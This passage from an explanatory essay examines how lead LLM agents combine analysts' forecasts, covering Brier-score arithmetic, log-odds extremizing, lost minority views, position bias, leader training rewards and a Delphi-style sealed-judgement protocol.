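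> Four analysts who had not read the loan agreement put the risk at 10–25%. The fifth put it at 70% because the agreement lets the bank demand early repayment if earnings fall below a threshold, and the latest earnings are close to it.

The reader can now check the agreement. Let q be the chance that a₄ has read it correctly. If a₄ is right, the risk is 0.70. If not, the best estimate is 0.175, the mean of the other four. The overall probability is:

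0.70q + 0.175(1 − q)

At q = 0.2 this gives 0.28, so the plain mean amounts to a one-in-five chance that a₄ is right. A forecast of 0.28 then has an expected Brier score of 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.202. If L checks the agreement first and forecasts either 0.70 or 0.175, the expected score is:

0.2 × 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.175 × 0.825 = 0.158

The searching supervisor is meant to produce that improvement. A lead agent that only rereads the five reports has to guess q, and Alur and colleagues' supervisor seems to have guessed too high.

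### How the writer can bias the report

The statistical correction in the AIA Forecaster can make a disputed forecast look more certain. Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, so the system multiplies the log-odds of its forecast by √3:

ln[p̂ / (1 − p̂)] = √3 × ln[p / (1 − p)]

This correction moves the fund's mean from 0.28 to 0.16, and would move the median from 0.20 to 0.08. It helped a good deal on average. But it depends only on the combined figure, so a 28% shared by all five analysts and a 28% that hides a₄'s warning both become 16%. For this company, the change improves the expected score only if the true risk is below 22%. A report that uses such a correction should also give the uncorrected forecasts.

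A reader who sees only the final answer can't tell how much disagreement there was behind it, even when it is right. Watanabe and Sun (2026), in *Empirical Cumulative Distribution Function Clustering for LLM-based Agent System Analysis*, had GPT-4o mini answer each question ten times and used the answer closest in meaning to the average as the final one. Even on topics where every final answer was correct, some of the individual answers were wrong.

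A lead agent can also lose a correct minority view. Tian and colleagues' four-model team had to work out how many of six stars a certain telescope instrument could observe properly in an hour. Claude correctly answered two, because Canopus is so bright that it would overwhelm the detector. The other three agents answered three, and Gemini's version won the vote. One voter praised Gemini's answer for recognising that Canopus would overwhelm the detector. According to Tian and colleagues, Gemini had missed this, so the voter seems to have credited Gemini with Claude's argument. In this system the winner also writes the final response, so the dissenter has to rely on an opponent to summarise its case.

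The order of the reports may also matter, because language models that compare texts often favour the text in a particular position. With five reports, a developer can run L five times and rotate the order, so that each report appears once in every position. If the conclusion changes, the developer should not trust any single run. L may also favour analysts that run on its own model, as the Snopes experiment suggested. Removing the model names would not hide a familiar writing style.

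### Training the lead agent

Training can make a lead agent better at using other agents' answers. Estornell and colleagues trained only the leader and left its three analysts unchanged. The analysts were small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and each answered every training question four times. The researchers dropped any question for which at least nine of the twelve answers were right, so that the leader practised on cases where it could not safely follow the majority.

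The leader then wrote several answers to the same question, each time with one answer from each analyst in its prompt. Every attempt earned a reward R of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, plus a reward for correct formatting. The training signal for attempt i was its advantage over the group:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R)

If three of eight attempts are right, each right one gets 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and each wrong one gets −0.375. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

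Rewarding a leader only for a correct answer teaches it to choose the right answer, but gives it no credit for reporting a dissent or stating how sure it is. A forecaster rewarded only for giving a probability on the correct side of 50% would likewise get the same reward for 51% as for 99%. Using the Brier score as the penalty would fix this, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. To teach the leader to explain a minority view, the reward would also have to depend on the report's text.

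### Do forecasters gain from reading other forecasts?

The ten agents in the AIA Forecaster never see each other's work. The closest the study comes to an exchange is a test in which agents could see the market price, a forecast by a crowd of traders. On 76 questions, the price alone scored 0.096.

| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

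Seeing the price helped in both cases, but the agent without search would have done better by copying the price than by adjusting it. The agent with search beat both the price and the forecasts it made without seeing the price, although 76 questions are too few to be sure of small differences. Alur and colleagues do not report the score of a simple average of the price and the forecasts that scored 0.085, so showing the agent the price may have been no better than averaging it in afterwards. On the 1,610 market questions, a weighted average with about one third of the weight on the system and two thirds on the price scored 0.106, better than either alone.

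Traders may know things that an agent doesn't. Unless forecasting agents that use the same model find different evidence in their searches, they will probably converge and keep their shared error, as the agents in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment did.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to pool expert judgements. It is designed to let experts benefit from exchanging views without the pressures of a committee. Experts first answer a questionnaire in private. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again in private. This usually continues for several rounds, and the result is often the median answer from the last round.

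As in the Delphi method, agents in the AIA Forecaster first answer privately, but they have no second round in which to revise their answers, because only the supervisor sees the disagreements. Claude Code's teammates can revise their views, but they know who sent each message and don't have to record an opinion before they start talking.

Names affected voting in the studies by Tian and colleagues and by Bito and colleagues, which gives some support to Delphi's anonymity. But anonymous feedback can still cause convergence, as it did among the Zurich students. A Delphi facilitator, like a lead agent, can also decide which reasons to pass on.

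### Sealing the first judgement

A team of agents could adapt Delphi so that analysts exchange evidence before they see any opinions:

1. Each analyst researches the question alone and submits a probability, its reasons and its sources. The software stores these before any analyst can read another's work.
2. The software gives everyone the facts and sources, without names or probabilities.
3. Each analyst privately submits a second probability and identifies any new fact that changed its view.
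4. L searches for evidence on the remaining disagreements. It departs from the average only if it finds some.
5. The report gives both sets of probabilities and explains any dissent that remains.

Recording each analyst's judgement before and after discussion helps a reader tell whether the analyst corrected an error or just conformed. The four analysts other than a₄ have a visible reason to change if they move from around 0.2 to around 0.6 after reading the loan agreement. But if a₄ drops from 0.70 to 0.25 and nobody has produced a fact against its reading of the agreement, L should ask why a₄ changed its judgement.

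Researchers have tested parts of this procedure. The first step has the strongest support, since averaging independent forecasts clearly beat using a single forecast. The HiddenBench experiment by He and colleagues supports the second step, because agents did best when they exchanged facts without arguments. But the experiment used puzzles with reliable facts, and real sources can be wrong or all repeat the same mistake.

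The third step is less certain. Hao and colleagues found that agents often change their answers just by reconsidering alone, so a test of second forecasts would need a control group that revises without new evidence. The fourth step resembles the AIA supervisor, whose improvement over the mean was small and may have disappeared after the statistical correction. None of these studies ran all five steps together.

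The fifth step changes only what the reader sees, so forecast accuracy scores cannot test it. A fair test would give some readers only the mean and others the full record, then compare their decisions, much as the Earnings2Insights competition did with investment reports.
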